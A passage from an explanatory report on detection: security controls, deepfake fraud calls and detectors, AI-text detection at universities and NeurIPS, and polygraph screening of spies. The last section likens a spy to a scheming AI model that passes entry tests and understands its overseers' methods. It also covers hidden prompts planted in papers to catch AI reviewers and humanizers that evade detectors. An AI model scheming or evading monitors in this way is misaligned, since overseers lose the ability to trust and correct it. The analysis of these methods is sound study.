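Two procedural controls rank at the top, but multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, ranks at the bottom, even though it cut the risk to individual accounts by 99% in a Microsoft study. Woods and Seymour suspect that companies lose much of this benefit by introducing it inconsistently. They conclude that how well an organisation runs a control matters more than whether it has one. Marsh also did not adjust for other differences between the companies, and those that harden their systems are probably better run in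 general. Unfortunately, the review gives no separate result for allowlisting, the control that replaces detection most directly.

British organisations certified under Cyber Essentials, a government scheme of five basic technical controls, are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, according to NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency. This figure also needs care, because organisations that choose to get certified are unlikely to be typical. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations had a certificate.

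The strongest practical objection is the work of approving each new program, dealing with exceptions and reviewing the rules. NCSC NZ, New Zealand's cyber security agency, also warns that users with administrator rights can get around some kinds of rule. AV-Comparatives found that "zero trust" features, which trust nothing by default, suit tightly controlled machines such as kiosks, but that on ordinary office computers the burden and disruption often outweigh the benefit. AV-Comparatives tests antivirus products, so it may be inclined towards that view, but Australia's experience supports the point about burden.

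ASD's main advice to organisations is the Essential Eight: allowlisting, restricted administrator rights, multi-factor authentication, regular backups, limits on Microsoft Office macros (small programs inside documents), hardening of applications, and prompt patching of applications and of operating systems. Many Australian government bodies have had to meet the second-highest maturity level on all eight since July 2022. Only 22% of the bodies ASD surveyed did so in 2025, according to its report *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025). The share was 48% for allowlisting alone, down from 57% two years earlier, mainly because ASD had tightened the requirements in response to living off the land. Outdated technology had hindered 59% of the bodies in implementing the Essential Eight.

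None of the eight is a malware scanner, although ASD tells organisations to keep their antivirus software when they introduce allowlisting. These priorities seem right for a government department or a hospital, where one missed program could stop all work. If the scanner misses a malicious program, the program still can't run, or it runs with few rights and destroys only what a backup can restore. The many agencies that have yet to meet the standard rely on the scanner more than ASD intends. Most home users rely on it almost entirely, and they are probably right to, because they have much less to lose and nobody to maintain a list of approved programs.

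## Faked voices and faces in fraud calls

A deepfake is an image, recording or live video in which AI has generated or altered a person's face or voice. Fraudsters use deepfakes in phone and video calls much as they use forged addresses in business email compromise, to make an employee think a request comes from the boss. Recognising a colleague's voice used to be a fairly good way to detect impostors, and many companies relied on it without calling it a security control.

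In 2019 criminals used a clone of a chief executive's voice to tell an executive at a UK energy firm to send €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary. The fraud was discovered after a follow-up call raised suspicion, according to Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models*. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup authorised transfers of $25.5 million during a video conference with several fake colleagues. The company discovered the fraud weeks later, when it reconciled its accounts.

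Two other attempts failed. In 2024 someone impersonated Ferrari's chief executive, and the executive on the other end stopped the fraud during the exchange by asking a personal question that only the real chief executive could answer. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes the other case, from 2026. A job applicant impersonated a real executive in an online interview with a Japanese IT company, using video that outside analysts judge was probably AI-generated. The applicant asked to work entirely remotely, and ended the interview on hearing that the job required attendance in person. A check of the CV led to the real executive only afterwards.

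Help Net Security points out that automatic detectors played no part in the first three outcomes. In Japan, the analysts examined the recording after the applicant had left.

### The traces detectors look for

Like virus scanners, most deepfake detectors look for traces that the attacker's tools leave behind. Ho and colleagues at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, describe four kinds of trace. They also describe a further assumption behind detection, that the traces survive transmission to the viewer.

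| Trace | What the detector looks for | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Seams where a swapped face meets the original picture, or odd skin texture | Newer generators create the whole frame, so there is no seam |
| Frequency | Regular patterns in the fine detail, such as a faint checkerboard | Mixed generation methods and later processing change or erase the pattern |
| Temporal | Flicker, unnatural movement, or a face that changes slightly between frames | Newer generators keep frames consistent with one another |
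| Biological | Unnatural blinking or gaze, or the wrong changes in skin colour from the pulse | High-resolution generators can imitate these signs |
| Survival under compression | Any of the above, after the clip has gone through an app or a website | Compression, re-encoding and screen capture remove fine detail |

The last row matters most for fraud calls. Conferencing software compresses the picture, suppresses background noise and fills in gaps, so it may remove a trace without the fraudster doing anything. Some old traces still appear, however. The analysts in the Japanese case noticed a strange hairline, misaligned eyes and lips that did not match the sound, which are spatial and temporal signs.

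Speech detectors have a similar weakness. The best ones rely on tiny flaws in the sound wave, according to King's (2026) survey *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, which he mostly wrote in 2025. Some of these flaws come from neural audio codecs, AI systems that compress sound and turn it back into speech. King thinks phone and video services may adopt the same codecs for ordinary calls, in which case genuine speech would contain these flaws too.

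### From the benchmark to the call

Researchers have known for years that detectors do worse on unfamiliar material. Facebook and its partners launched the Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2019, and 2,114 participants competed to build the best video detector. The top entry got 82.56% of the public test videos right. The organisers then ran the entries on 10,000 videos that no competitor had seen. The winner, which had ranked fourth on the public test, got 65.18% of these right, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020).

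The competition's scoring penalized confident mistakes heavily. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) reports that 60% of submissions scored about as well as, or better than, giving every hidden video a 50% chance of being fake, which means the other 40% scored worse.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on clips and pictures that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. The AUC of open-source detectors was on average 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than in the detectors' original papers. One video detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.63. The best commercial products classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images correctly. The collection was probably harder to classify than an ordinary social media feed, because people often submitted material they could not judge themselves. However,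 the commercial products' audio score may be too high, because the researchers had used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings.

Results from 2026 look much the same with newer generators. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on short, silent clips of people speaking, made with seven recent video generators. One detector's AUC fell from 0.94 on an earlier benchmark to 0.50, the level of chance, on the new clips. The best detector reached only 0.70. For still images, *LAION-Mobile* (2026) reports that no detector in its test caught more than 13.5% of modern fakes at a 5% false alarm rate.

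Ordinary editing also makes detectors less accurate. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, found that one detector's accuracy fell from 99% on a benchmark to 69% on clips from social media. Subtitles, stickers and scrolling comments all reduced accuracy in their experiments. Heavy skin smoothing, a common beauty filter, raised another detector's false alarm rate from 27% to 39%, so an honest job applicant who uses such a filter could be wrongly flagged.

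Much of this failure comes from old training data, which defenders can replace. All nine detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested had been trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces. Retraining the best one on clips from a single new generator raised its AUC to at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators, none of which were in its training data, but left it at about 0.70 on the fourth. Retraining on clips from a different new generator hardly changed its average AUC, and using a third lowered it. Retraining can work very well, but it seems hard to know in advance which examples will help.

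Detecting fake speech looks more promising. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the miss rate at the threshold where it equals the false alarm rate. The Amphion Team's *Teffic-Audio* (2026) achieved an equal error rate of 1.454% across 14 collections of real and fake speech. But King considers detecting speech from an unfamiliar generation method the hardest problem in the field, and says every detector will flag some genuine speech. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) also cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress on deepfake benchmarks to shortcuts, like the one used by the malicious-app detector that had learned to tell two app stores apart.

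In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a fraud call. They played real and fake speech through Zoom, WeChat and five other services and recorded the output. A detector trained on the original recordings had an equal error rate of 5.42% on similar recordings and 13.79% on the call audio. Versions trained on eight older public collections had error rates of 34% to 49% on the calls, where guessing would give 50%. Training on matched pairs of recordings, from before and after transmission, lowered the rate on calls to 6.77%.

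That is a large improvement, but if 100 of a company's 100,000 calls were fake, the detector would still flag nearly 6,800 genuine calls along with about 93 fakes. Hanging up on every flagged caller would drive away too many customers, but a flag could still be a good reason to ring back.

### How well people do

Viewers in the study by Shykula and colleagues correctly identified 52.6% of the fake videos and 76.0% of the real ones. They called one generator's clips fake about as often as they did real videos, so they apparently saw no difference. Several automatic detectors did fairly well on those clips, with AUCs of about 0.8. Detectors can therefore pick up traces that people can't see, which is a reason to keep using them even when their overall scores are poor.

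Results are more encouraging for still images. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed 524 people faces from five generators. Before participants received any training, their average accuracy on single images ranged from about 57% for StyleGAN2 (2020) to about 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024). Accuracy was about 78% for images made through GPT-5. Newer fakes were not always harder to spot, partly because some looked too polished.

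A short lesson improved people's accuracy in most conditions, and the benefit lasted at least five months. However, a general lesson covering all five generators made people more likely to call real photographs fake in three of the five groups. Lessons about a single generator didn't have this effect, but someone who answers a call doesn't know which generator the caller might be using.

Participants in both studies were asked to look for fakes, and had no boss waiting for an answer. The results are therefore little evidence of how well an employee would spot a fake in a video meeting while thinking about the payment.

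### Checks that don't depend on the face or voice

A callback to a number already on file is an out-of-band check, like the bank's call to the finance director in the opening example. The employee doesn't have to judge whether the voice or face is real, and the quality of the fake doesn't matter, because the fraudster isn't on the new line. To defeat the check, he would have to take over the director's phone or get a false number into the company's records first. The callback is worthless if the employee uses a number supplied in the suspicious call.

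A shared-knowledge question, like the one at Ferrari, tests what the caller knows, which even a perfect copy of someone's face doesn't provide. It is quicker than a callback but weaker, since the fraudster may have read the executive's messages or found the answer online. It also takes place on the fraudster's channel, so it isn't an out-of-band check, and it depends on someone thinking to ask.

Split authorisation, such as the bank's second approval, forces the fraudster to deceive two people, who may notice different things. Arup's loss suggests this could fail if both approvers join the same call, because a conference full of fake colleagues might convince two people as easily as one. The second approver should therefore confirm the request separately.

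The Japanese company's attendance requirement worked similarly. The interviewers didn't have to notice the strange hairline, and an honest applicant could have met the requirement by turning up. It wouldn't help a company that hires people on other continents and never meets them.

### Detecting a fake and preventing the loss

Ho and colleagues argue that deepfake research has measured the wrong thing for fraud calls. Benchmarks test whether a detector can identify a fake clip, not whether it keeps a company from losing money. Even a perfect detector could fail to prevent the loss if it warned the employee after the transfer, if the employee ignored the warning, or if there was no way to check the caller's identity.

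They propose judging the whole defence, including the employee, with two main measures:

attack prevention rate = attacks stopped before the harmful action / all attacks

benign pass-through rate = legitimate interactions that proceed without unnecessary intervention / all legitimate interactions

Blocking every call would give a perfect attack prevention rate, so that rate and the benign pass-through rate should be considered together. In one of their examples, a company has 100,000 interactions, of which 100 are attacks. With an attack prevention rate of 90% and a benign pass-through rate of 99%, its defence stops 90 attacks and interrupts 999 legitimate interactions, so only about one intervention in twelve stops a real attack. Raising the pass-through rate to 99.9% would increase that to almost one in two.

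Whether one in twelve is good enough depends on how disruptive the intervention is. A callback takes a few minutes, which is a reasonable delay before a $25 million transfer but tiresome before a routine chat. A company can also apply the check only to large transfers and changes of bank details, where attacks are presumably more common. It still has to decide which callbacks count as unnecessary. If it counts every callback to an honest caller as unnecessary, a strict callback rule will have a very poor pass-through rate, even if nobody minds the delay.

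Ho and colleagues also want researchers to record the time between an intervention and the moment the employee can complete the harmful action. Arup's reconciliation came several weeks after that moment. They also recommend comparing each defence with a control group that has none, because some attacks would fail anyway. For example, the Ferrari executive might have refused to cooperate even without asking the question.

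They also suggest examining the conversation itself. Warning signs include a caller who lacks the authority for the request, wants to skip the usual process, or combines urgency with secrecy. This is still detection, and a real chief executive may sound the same during a confidential takeover. A patient fraudster can also avoid the signs by behaving normally.

All of this is still a proposal. Ho and colleagues have not built the benchmark or shown that analysing conversations prevents more fraud than examining the video alone. Their paper also includes no measurement of how often callbacks prevent attacks.

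### How far the cases support procedures

Help Net Security concludes that the controls known to have prevented deepfake fraud are procedural. The cases above point that way, but they are few and far from a random sample. An attempt is unlikely to make the news if software blocks the fake caller or a clerk stops it with a routine callback. Undiscovered frauds are missing too. Of the two attempts that failed, one ended because an executive thought to ask a good question, which only loosely counts as a procedure.

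The case for callbacks rests mainly on how they work, since a check that never uses the caller's face or voice can't get worse as fakes improve. But callbacks can fail if people don't make them. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with an invented call in which a fake chief executive says the board wants the deal done quietly and there is no time to consult anyone. An employee who can waive the callback may well do so for the boss. This kind of pressure is less likely to work if the payment system blocks the transfer until there is a second approval.

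Procedures are of little use to a platform that has to moderate millions of clips. It can't telephone the person shown in each one, and people who see a fake investment advertisement won't have a colleague to approve their payments. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* mentions fake videos of the Governor of the Bank of Italy used in such scams. Platforms need detectors to decide which clips human moderators should review first, and even imperfect detectors can help. The best commercial image detector tested by Chandra and colleagues missed 29% of fakes, but 99% of the images it flagged were fake. Well over half of the test images were fake, so the second figure would be lower on an ordinary platform. A platform could still make good use of that detector, but a bank would be unwise to rely on it when releasing large transfers.

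Platforms can also look for evidence of where a clip came from. Content credentials, which follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach a signed record of a file's origin and later edits. The signature works much like DKIM in email and makes it possible to detect changes to the record. A news agency can use credentials to show that a photograph came from its camera, and an AI company can use them to label its generated images. Watermarking is a related method that hides a signal in the generated sound or picture itself.

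Re-encoding a file or capturing it from a screen can remove its credentials. Many genuine clips have none, so missing credentials prove little. Fraudsters can also choose tools that add neither credentials nor watermarks. Even intact credentials establish only a file's origin, so a genuine video of a chief executive can still accompany a false payment request. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend combining credentials with callbacks and a second authorisation for high-value actions.

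## AI-written text: universities and conferences choose differently

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and teachers soon wanted a way to tell whether it had written their students' essays. In early 2023 the company offered a detector, a language model trained on human writing and on text from 34 AI models (Chakraborty, Bedi et al., 2023, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*). OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because it was not accurate enough.

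Innocent students were already getting into trouble. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) cites news reports of a detector for teachers that flagged an innocent student, and of a professor who froze grades after ChatGPT labelled students' papers as AI-written. It also cites *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2023). The bias probably arises because many early detectors measured how predictable a text's words were, and people writing in a second language, like language models, tend to choose common words and safe phrases.

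### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any detector can perform. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human writing. Take the set of all texts that a machine is more likely to write than a person. TV is the chance that a machine-written text falls in this set minus the chance that a human-written one does. It is 0 if machines and people write exactly alike, and 1 if no text could come from both.

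The texts that a detector flags are also a set, so its catch rate can never exceed its false alarm rate by more than TV. The largest area under the curve that this allows is:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.1, the best possible detector has an AUC of 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. If TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. A university could catch 90% of AI-written essays with a false alarm rate of 1% only if TV were at least 0.89, which means the two kinds of writing would have to overlap very little.

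The theorem doesn't specify the distance. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as language models improve, but their evidence came from a toy language and four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They acknowledge that measuring the distance for real text is extremely difficult. The assumption may also fail for chatbots, because developers train them to give helpful answers rather than to write like an average student.

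Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a detector can work even when the distance is small, if it has enough text. Suppose one coin lands heads 55% of the time and another 45% of the time. Their TV is 0.1, and a single toss does little to tell them apart. After 1,000 tosses, however, the first coin will have produced about 550 heads and the second about 450, so the two will rarely be confused. More writing samples help a detector in the same way, and the AUC limit approaches 1 as samples accumulate, as long as TV isn't zero. By their formula, a detector may need four times as many samples if the distance halves. A social media platform can collect hundreds of posts from one account, but a lecturer often has a single essay, and the student may have written half of it.

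### Better detectors and the policy cap

By 2025 the best commercial detectors had become very accurate on ordinary AI text. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news articles, novel excerpts, résumés and restaurant reviews, and had four AI models write matching ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the commercial detector Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them. An older open-source detector, trained on GPT-2's output, flagged 95% of the human passages.

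Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first choose a policy cap, the highest false alarm rate it will accept. It then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and compares the miss rates. This is fairer than giving every detector the same threshold, since a score of 0.9 can mean different things in different detectors.

| Detector | Miss rate with a 0.5% cap | Miss rate with a 1% cap |
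|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |

GPTZero's figure is 100% because it gave about 0.7% of the human passages scores above 0.9, so it could only get under the 0.5% cap by flagging nothing. Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds on the same passages they used for testing, so a university should expect somewhat worse results on its own students' essays.

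Suppose a university runs Pangram, with the false positive rate capped at 0.5%, on 10,000 honest essays and 1,000 AI-written ones. It would catch nearly all the AI essays and falsely flag up to 50 honest ones, so about 95% of the flags would be correct. As with spam, the base rate causes little trouble. The university would still have to decide what to do about the honest students it flagged, without knowing which ones they are.

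Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the detectors available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages by 99 authors as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, most of them fiction. A detector with a false alarm rate of half a percent could still flag none of 495 passages, but *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts.

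The detectors in Epoch's test missed at most two of 297 passages that AI models had written from a short prompt. When a model had first seen five passages by a particular author and imitated that author's style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of passages overall, and between 24% and 29% for scientific writing. Epoch counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6%.

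False alarms are easier to measure than misses, because any text from before ChatGPT is almost certainly human-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT and found that they rarely labelled these essays simply as AI. The paper could not estimate how many recent AI-written essays the detectors missed, because only the applicants know whether they used AI.

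### Edited and disguised text

These tests mostly use passages that are entirely human or entirely AI, but many students write a draft and ask an AI model to improve it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model polish the prose of published abstracts. GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% of the polished versions, and Pangram flagged 64% to 80%. The researchers then put the AI-written and AI-polished abstracts through a "humanizer", a commercial tool for disguising AI text, and both detectors missed at least 96% of the resulting texts. A student who uses a humanizer may therefore be less likely to be flagged than one who openly uses AI to polish their own writing.

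The comparison has weaknesses. In their polishing prompt, Karr and colleagues asked for prose that sounded more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar, and they didn't check whether the disguised abstracts still made sense. Their results also come from a single humanizer. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas tried a different one, and Pangram missed at most 5% of the disguised passages in any genre. Jabarian and Imas expected an arms race and recommended regular public audits of detectors, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

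Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 2% of recent, unaltered chemistry abstracts and 27% of theology ones. They warn that detectors treat disciplines unevenly and note that abstracts with long, academic words tend to score higher. But neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015 in any field, so it seems at least as likely that theologians have been using AI more than chemists have.

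### Universities turn to supervision

Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), advises universities to put redesigning assessment ahead of detecting AI use. TEQSA's *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible". It sets out three pathways for reform, all of which need some secure tasks, such as supervised exams, oral presentations or practical demonstrations.

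| Pathway | How it works | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Whole degree | Staff plan supervised tasks together and place them at important points in the degree | High transition costs, constant coordination, poor fit with flexible degrees |
| Every unit | Each unit has at least one secure task that students must complete satisfactorily to pass | Dozens of tasks to schedule, supervise and keep secure |
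| Mixed | Staff coordinate tasks across some groups of units and secure the other units one by one | Rules that vary for students, and a risk of leaving important skills unchecked |

The first pathway could eventually reduce the workload, because a degree may need fewer supervised tasks than it has now. The second is quicker to introduce. TEQSA warns that staff may fall back on timed exams under any of the pathways, which can make assessment less varied and worsen existing inequities.

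Several universities have rejected AI detectors. The University of Sydney never gave its staff access to them, according to its *False flags and broken trust* (2025). The university divides assessments into secure ones, which establish whether students have learned the material, and open ones, in which staff can't ban AI. The University of Cape Town stopped using the AI score from the plagiarism-software company Turnitin on 1 October 2025 and is promoting oral exams and observed group work instead, as Mashinini (2025) reports in *UCT scraps flawed AI detectors*.

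In New Zealand, Massey University had recently stopped using AI-detection software, and Auckland and Victoria didn't use it either, according to RNZ's *Universities give up using software to detect AI in students' work* (2025). Waikato and Lincoln still did.

The main objection to detectors is that they give only a probability, which nobody can check independently, as Wayne Bradshaw argues in James Cook University's *Researchers warn AI detection tools unfit for student assessment* (August 2026). Plagiarism software, by contrast, finds a matching source that anyone can compare with the essay. Bradshaw adds that running several detectors, or comparing an essay with the student's earlier work, tends to reinforce a suspicion without providing independent evidence. The university chose not to buy detectors.

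Experienced teachers don't seem to be a good substitute. Angela Feekery, a union representative at Massey, told RNZ that after 25 years of marking she knows what student writing looks like. But the University of Sydney cites a study in which researchers submitted wholly AI-written answers to take-home exams at a British university. Markers missed 94% of them, and on average the AI answers got better marks than the students' own.

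Supervision takes a lot of staff time. Java Grant, a teaching assistant at Auckland, told RNZ that in-person paper tests had "increased the workload hugely". By comparison, Pangram's fee in Jabarian and Imas's study averaged about two cents a passage. Supervision can also fail, particularly on computers. Massey gave up automated monitoring of online exams after a major technical failure, and Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist at Auckland, warned that students could hack such monitoring and even supposedly secure digital exams on campus.

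### A conference relies on a detector

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, made the opposite choice in 2026 for its position papers, which argue for a point of view. It required authors to write the final paper substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes, and to declare any AI use. The organisers then ran 969 submissions through Pangram. They rejected 178 (18.4%) and asked for evidence that another 123 (12.7%) complied with the rule (NeurIPS, 2026).

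Pangram divides a paper into short stretches of text, called windows, and flags each window where it estimates the probability of AI writing to be above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags. A score of 90% means that Pangram found signs of AI writing in nine out of ten windows, not that AI wrote 90% of the words.

| Outcome | Score | Further condition | Papers |
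|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | At least 90% | None | 77 |
| Rejected | At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above 80%, or had another paper rejected | 79 |
| Rejected | At least 50% | The authors denied using AI or made no declaration | 22 |
| Asked for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

The organisers checked the detector before acting on it. They ran it on 159 papers from a similar conference held in 2022, before ChatGPT, and all scored below 50%. They also worried that one AI-written passage could cause a whole window of 250 to 350 words to be flagged, so they switched to windows of about 100 words. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% dropped from 42.7% to 12.7%. The shorter windows also made the detector miss more AI-written text, and three of ten papers written by ChatGPT now scored below 90%. The organisers accepted these misses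 to avoid false accusations.

They then had a model edit ten passages from the 2022 papers in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after proofreading or light copy-editing, but it flagged the clearly forbidden uses. This is hard to reconcile with the high flag rates that Karr and colleagues found for polished abstracts, though that study's prompt called for more rewriting, and it used a lower threshold and an earlier version of Pangram. Ten passages are also very few when the outcome for 301 papers depends on the line between editing and writing. The original 2022 papers can't show whether Pangram draws that line correctly, because they were written without ChatGPT.

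The universities' objections apply to NeurIPS too. To keep a paper under review, authors in the group of 123 had to supply a version history showing that they had developed the substance before using AI and that the AI's edits had added nothing substantive. The University of Sydney says that common AI tools can easily generate drafts and revision histories. It also says that a missing draft does not prove guilt, and that students must know in advance if they have to submit drafts. The NeurIPS policy asked authors for a declaration but did not tell them to save their drafts. Another weakness is that a paper scoring 80% could be rejected because of an author's other submissions, with no ordinary right of appeal.

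NeurIPS argues that the research community shouldn't have to bear the burden of drawing fine distinctions between responsible and irresponsible AI use, and that authors who use AI heavily should keep records.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers because reviewers associated with them had used AI in their reviews after agreeing not to. It did not use a generic text detector, and a person verified every flag, according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026).

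Some conferences have hidden instructions in the papers they send to reviewers so that AI-written reviews will be identifiable. This can provide better evidence than a judgment of style, but the practice has critics. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, a NeurIPS reviewer says he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden text.

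### Why they chose differently

A student faces far more checks than a conference author. If a university runs a detector with a 0.5% false alarm rate on 40 of an honest student's essays over a degree, and the errors are independent, the student has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on students who naturally write like a machine, which is arguably worse. A researcher whose conference paper is rejected can usually submit it elsewhere, but news reports cited by the University of Sydney describe withheld grades, failed subjects and damaged graduation prospects for students who were falsely accused.

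Universities and conferences also place the burden of proof differently. At Sydney, the university has to prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities, and a detector's score doesn't count as credible evidence. NeurIPS puts the burden on the author, which makes a detector much easier to use.

Failing to detect AI-written text matters less to a conference than to a university. Reviewers still read an AI-written paper that gets past the detector and can reject it if it is poor. A university that misses AI-written work may certify someone who hasn't learned the subject, and reviewing the essay more carefully won't reveal that.

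Many NeurIPS authors apparently made little effort to hide their use of AI. With the original windows, 28% of submissions scored 100%, which would be surprising if their authors had used an effective humanizer. Now that the thresholds are public, authors can test their drafts before submitting, so the same detector may catch fewer of them next year. Students already do this, according to Feekery, and every assignment gives them a reason to learn how.

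Even so, NeurIPS had few procedural alternatives. It can't supervise hundreds of authors who write over several months in different countries. Accepting papers only from trusted authors, as *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* proposes for magazines, would exclude newcomers.

Most universities can supervise students in person, which makes the detector's weaknesses easier to avoid. This is harder for fully online degrees, and remote interviews may be vulnerable to faked faces and voices. TEQSA says that universities should carefully consider degrees that depend on fully online assessment, and that they now need to scrutinise whether any task completed digitally can show that a student has learned.

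## Polygraph screening for spies

A spy inside an intelligence agency resembles a scheming AI model more closely than a spammer does. He passed the entry tests, does useful work, and may understand the agency's methods as well as the people who apply them do. US agencies have used the polygraph, or lie detector, as one way to look for such insiders.

A polygraph records a person's pulse, blood pressure, breathing and skin conductivity while an examiner asks questions. In the most common format, the comparison question test, the examiner mixes relevant questions, which are about the matter being investigated, with comparison questions, which most people tend to lie about, such as whether they have ever stolen anything from work. According to *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, the theory is that liars react more strongly to the relevant questions and honest people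 to the comparison questions.

None of these bodily responses is specific to lying. An honest employee who fears a false accusation may react as a liar would, and a liar who feels safe may hardly react. People can also alter each of these responses on purpose.

### What the 2003 review found

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is still the standard review of the evidence. It examined whether the polygraph was good enough to screen employees, especially at the Department of Energy's laboratories. Fifty-seven studies met its minimum standards, but most of the relevant research was too weak to have won funding from the main US science agencies.

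The laboratory studies covered 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers, some of whom had committed a mock crime. The median AUC was 0.86. Seven field studies of 582 tests from real investigations had a median AUC of 0.89. Results varied a lot between studies. At a false alarm rate of about 10%, some tests caught 43% of the guilty and others caught all of them.

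The National Research Council thought that even these figures overstated the polygraph's accuracy in ordinary use. Volunteers in a laboratory have little to lose, and examiners in the field often know the evidence before they start. Field researchers also often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty. An examiner may press a guilty person who fails the test until he confesses, which confirms the result. A guilty person who passes may not confess, so the miss may never enter the data. Asking a second examiner to review the charts doesn't solve this. *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research* argues that a disagreement between two examiners shows only that their opinions differ.

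Screening is even harder than investigating a specific incident, which is what all 57 studies examined. In an investigation, the examiner can ask whether someone took a particular file home yesterday. A screening examiner has to ask something like whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and an honest employee who once said slightly too much at dinner may not know the true answer. The review concluded that tests about specific incidents perform well above chance but well below perfection, at least on people who haven't learned how to resist them, and that screening tests are almost certainly less accurate.

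### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council considered a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed a polygraph with an AUC of 0.90, which is better than it expected any real polygraph to achieve. The agency could choose a sensitive threshold or a lenient one.

| Result | Sensitive threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
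| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the sensitive threshold, the agency has to investigate about 200 people for each spy it finds. With the lenient one, the polygraph classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would be correct 99.9% of the time.

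Doctors often deal with a similar problem by giving everyone who tests positive a second, more accurate test. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so investigators would have to use ordinary methods to check all 1,606 people who failed it. The alternative is to end or interrupt the careers of loyal people on very weak evidence.

The Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and the FBI reported that very few of their employees failed polygraph screening. The National Research Council pointed out that a programme can have so few failures only if it misses most of the deceptive people it tests, even if none of them tries to fool the test. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it for employee screening.

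### What has changed since

The Department of Energy cut its polygraph screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Concentrating screening on the most sensitive jobs reduces the number of false alarms but doesn't make each test more accurate.

Researchers still disagree about that accuracy. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018) found that the quality of research had changed little in fifteen years and that the 2003 conclusions still stood. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) combined 138 sets of results and was more favourable. It concluded that the test can be accurate and that laboratory findings carry over to real cases, although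 it acknowledged limitations in the field research and problems in the profession that lower accuracy in practice. The paper lists Converus, a company that sells lie-detection technology, among its authors' affiliations.

Even accuracy that looks good in an experiment is too low for screening. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, the polygraph correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty participants and 15 of 17 innocent ones. If it did equally well on the 10,000 employees, it would catch about nine of the spies and flag nearly 1,200 loyal people. The researchers also excluded five examinations from scoring, two of them of innocent people, because the examiner noticed participants trying to influence their readings. Spies would presumably be among the people most likely to try this, so the experiment is a poor guide to how well the polygraph would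 catch them.

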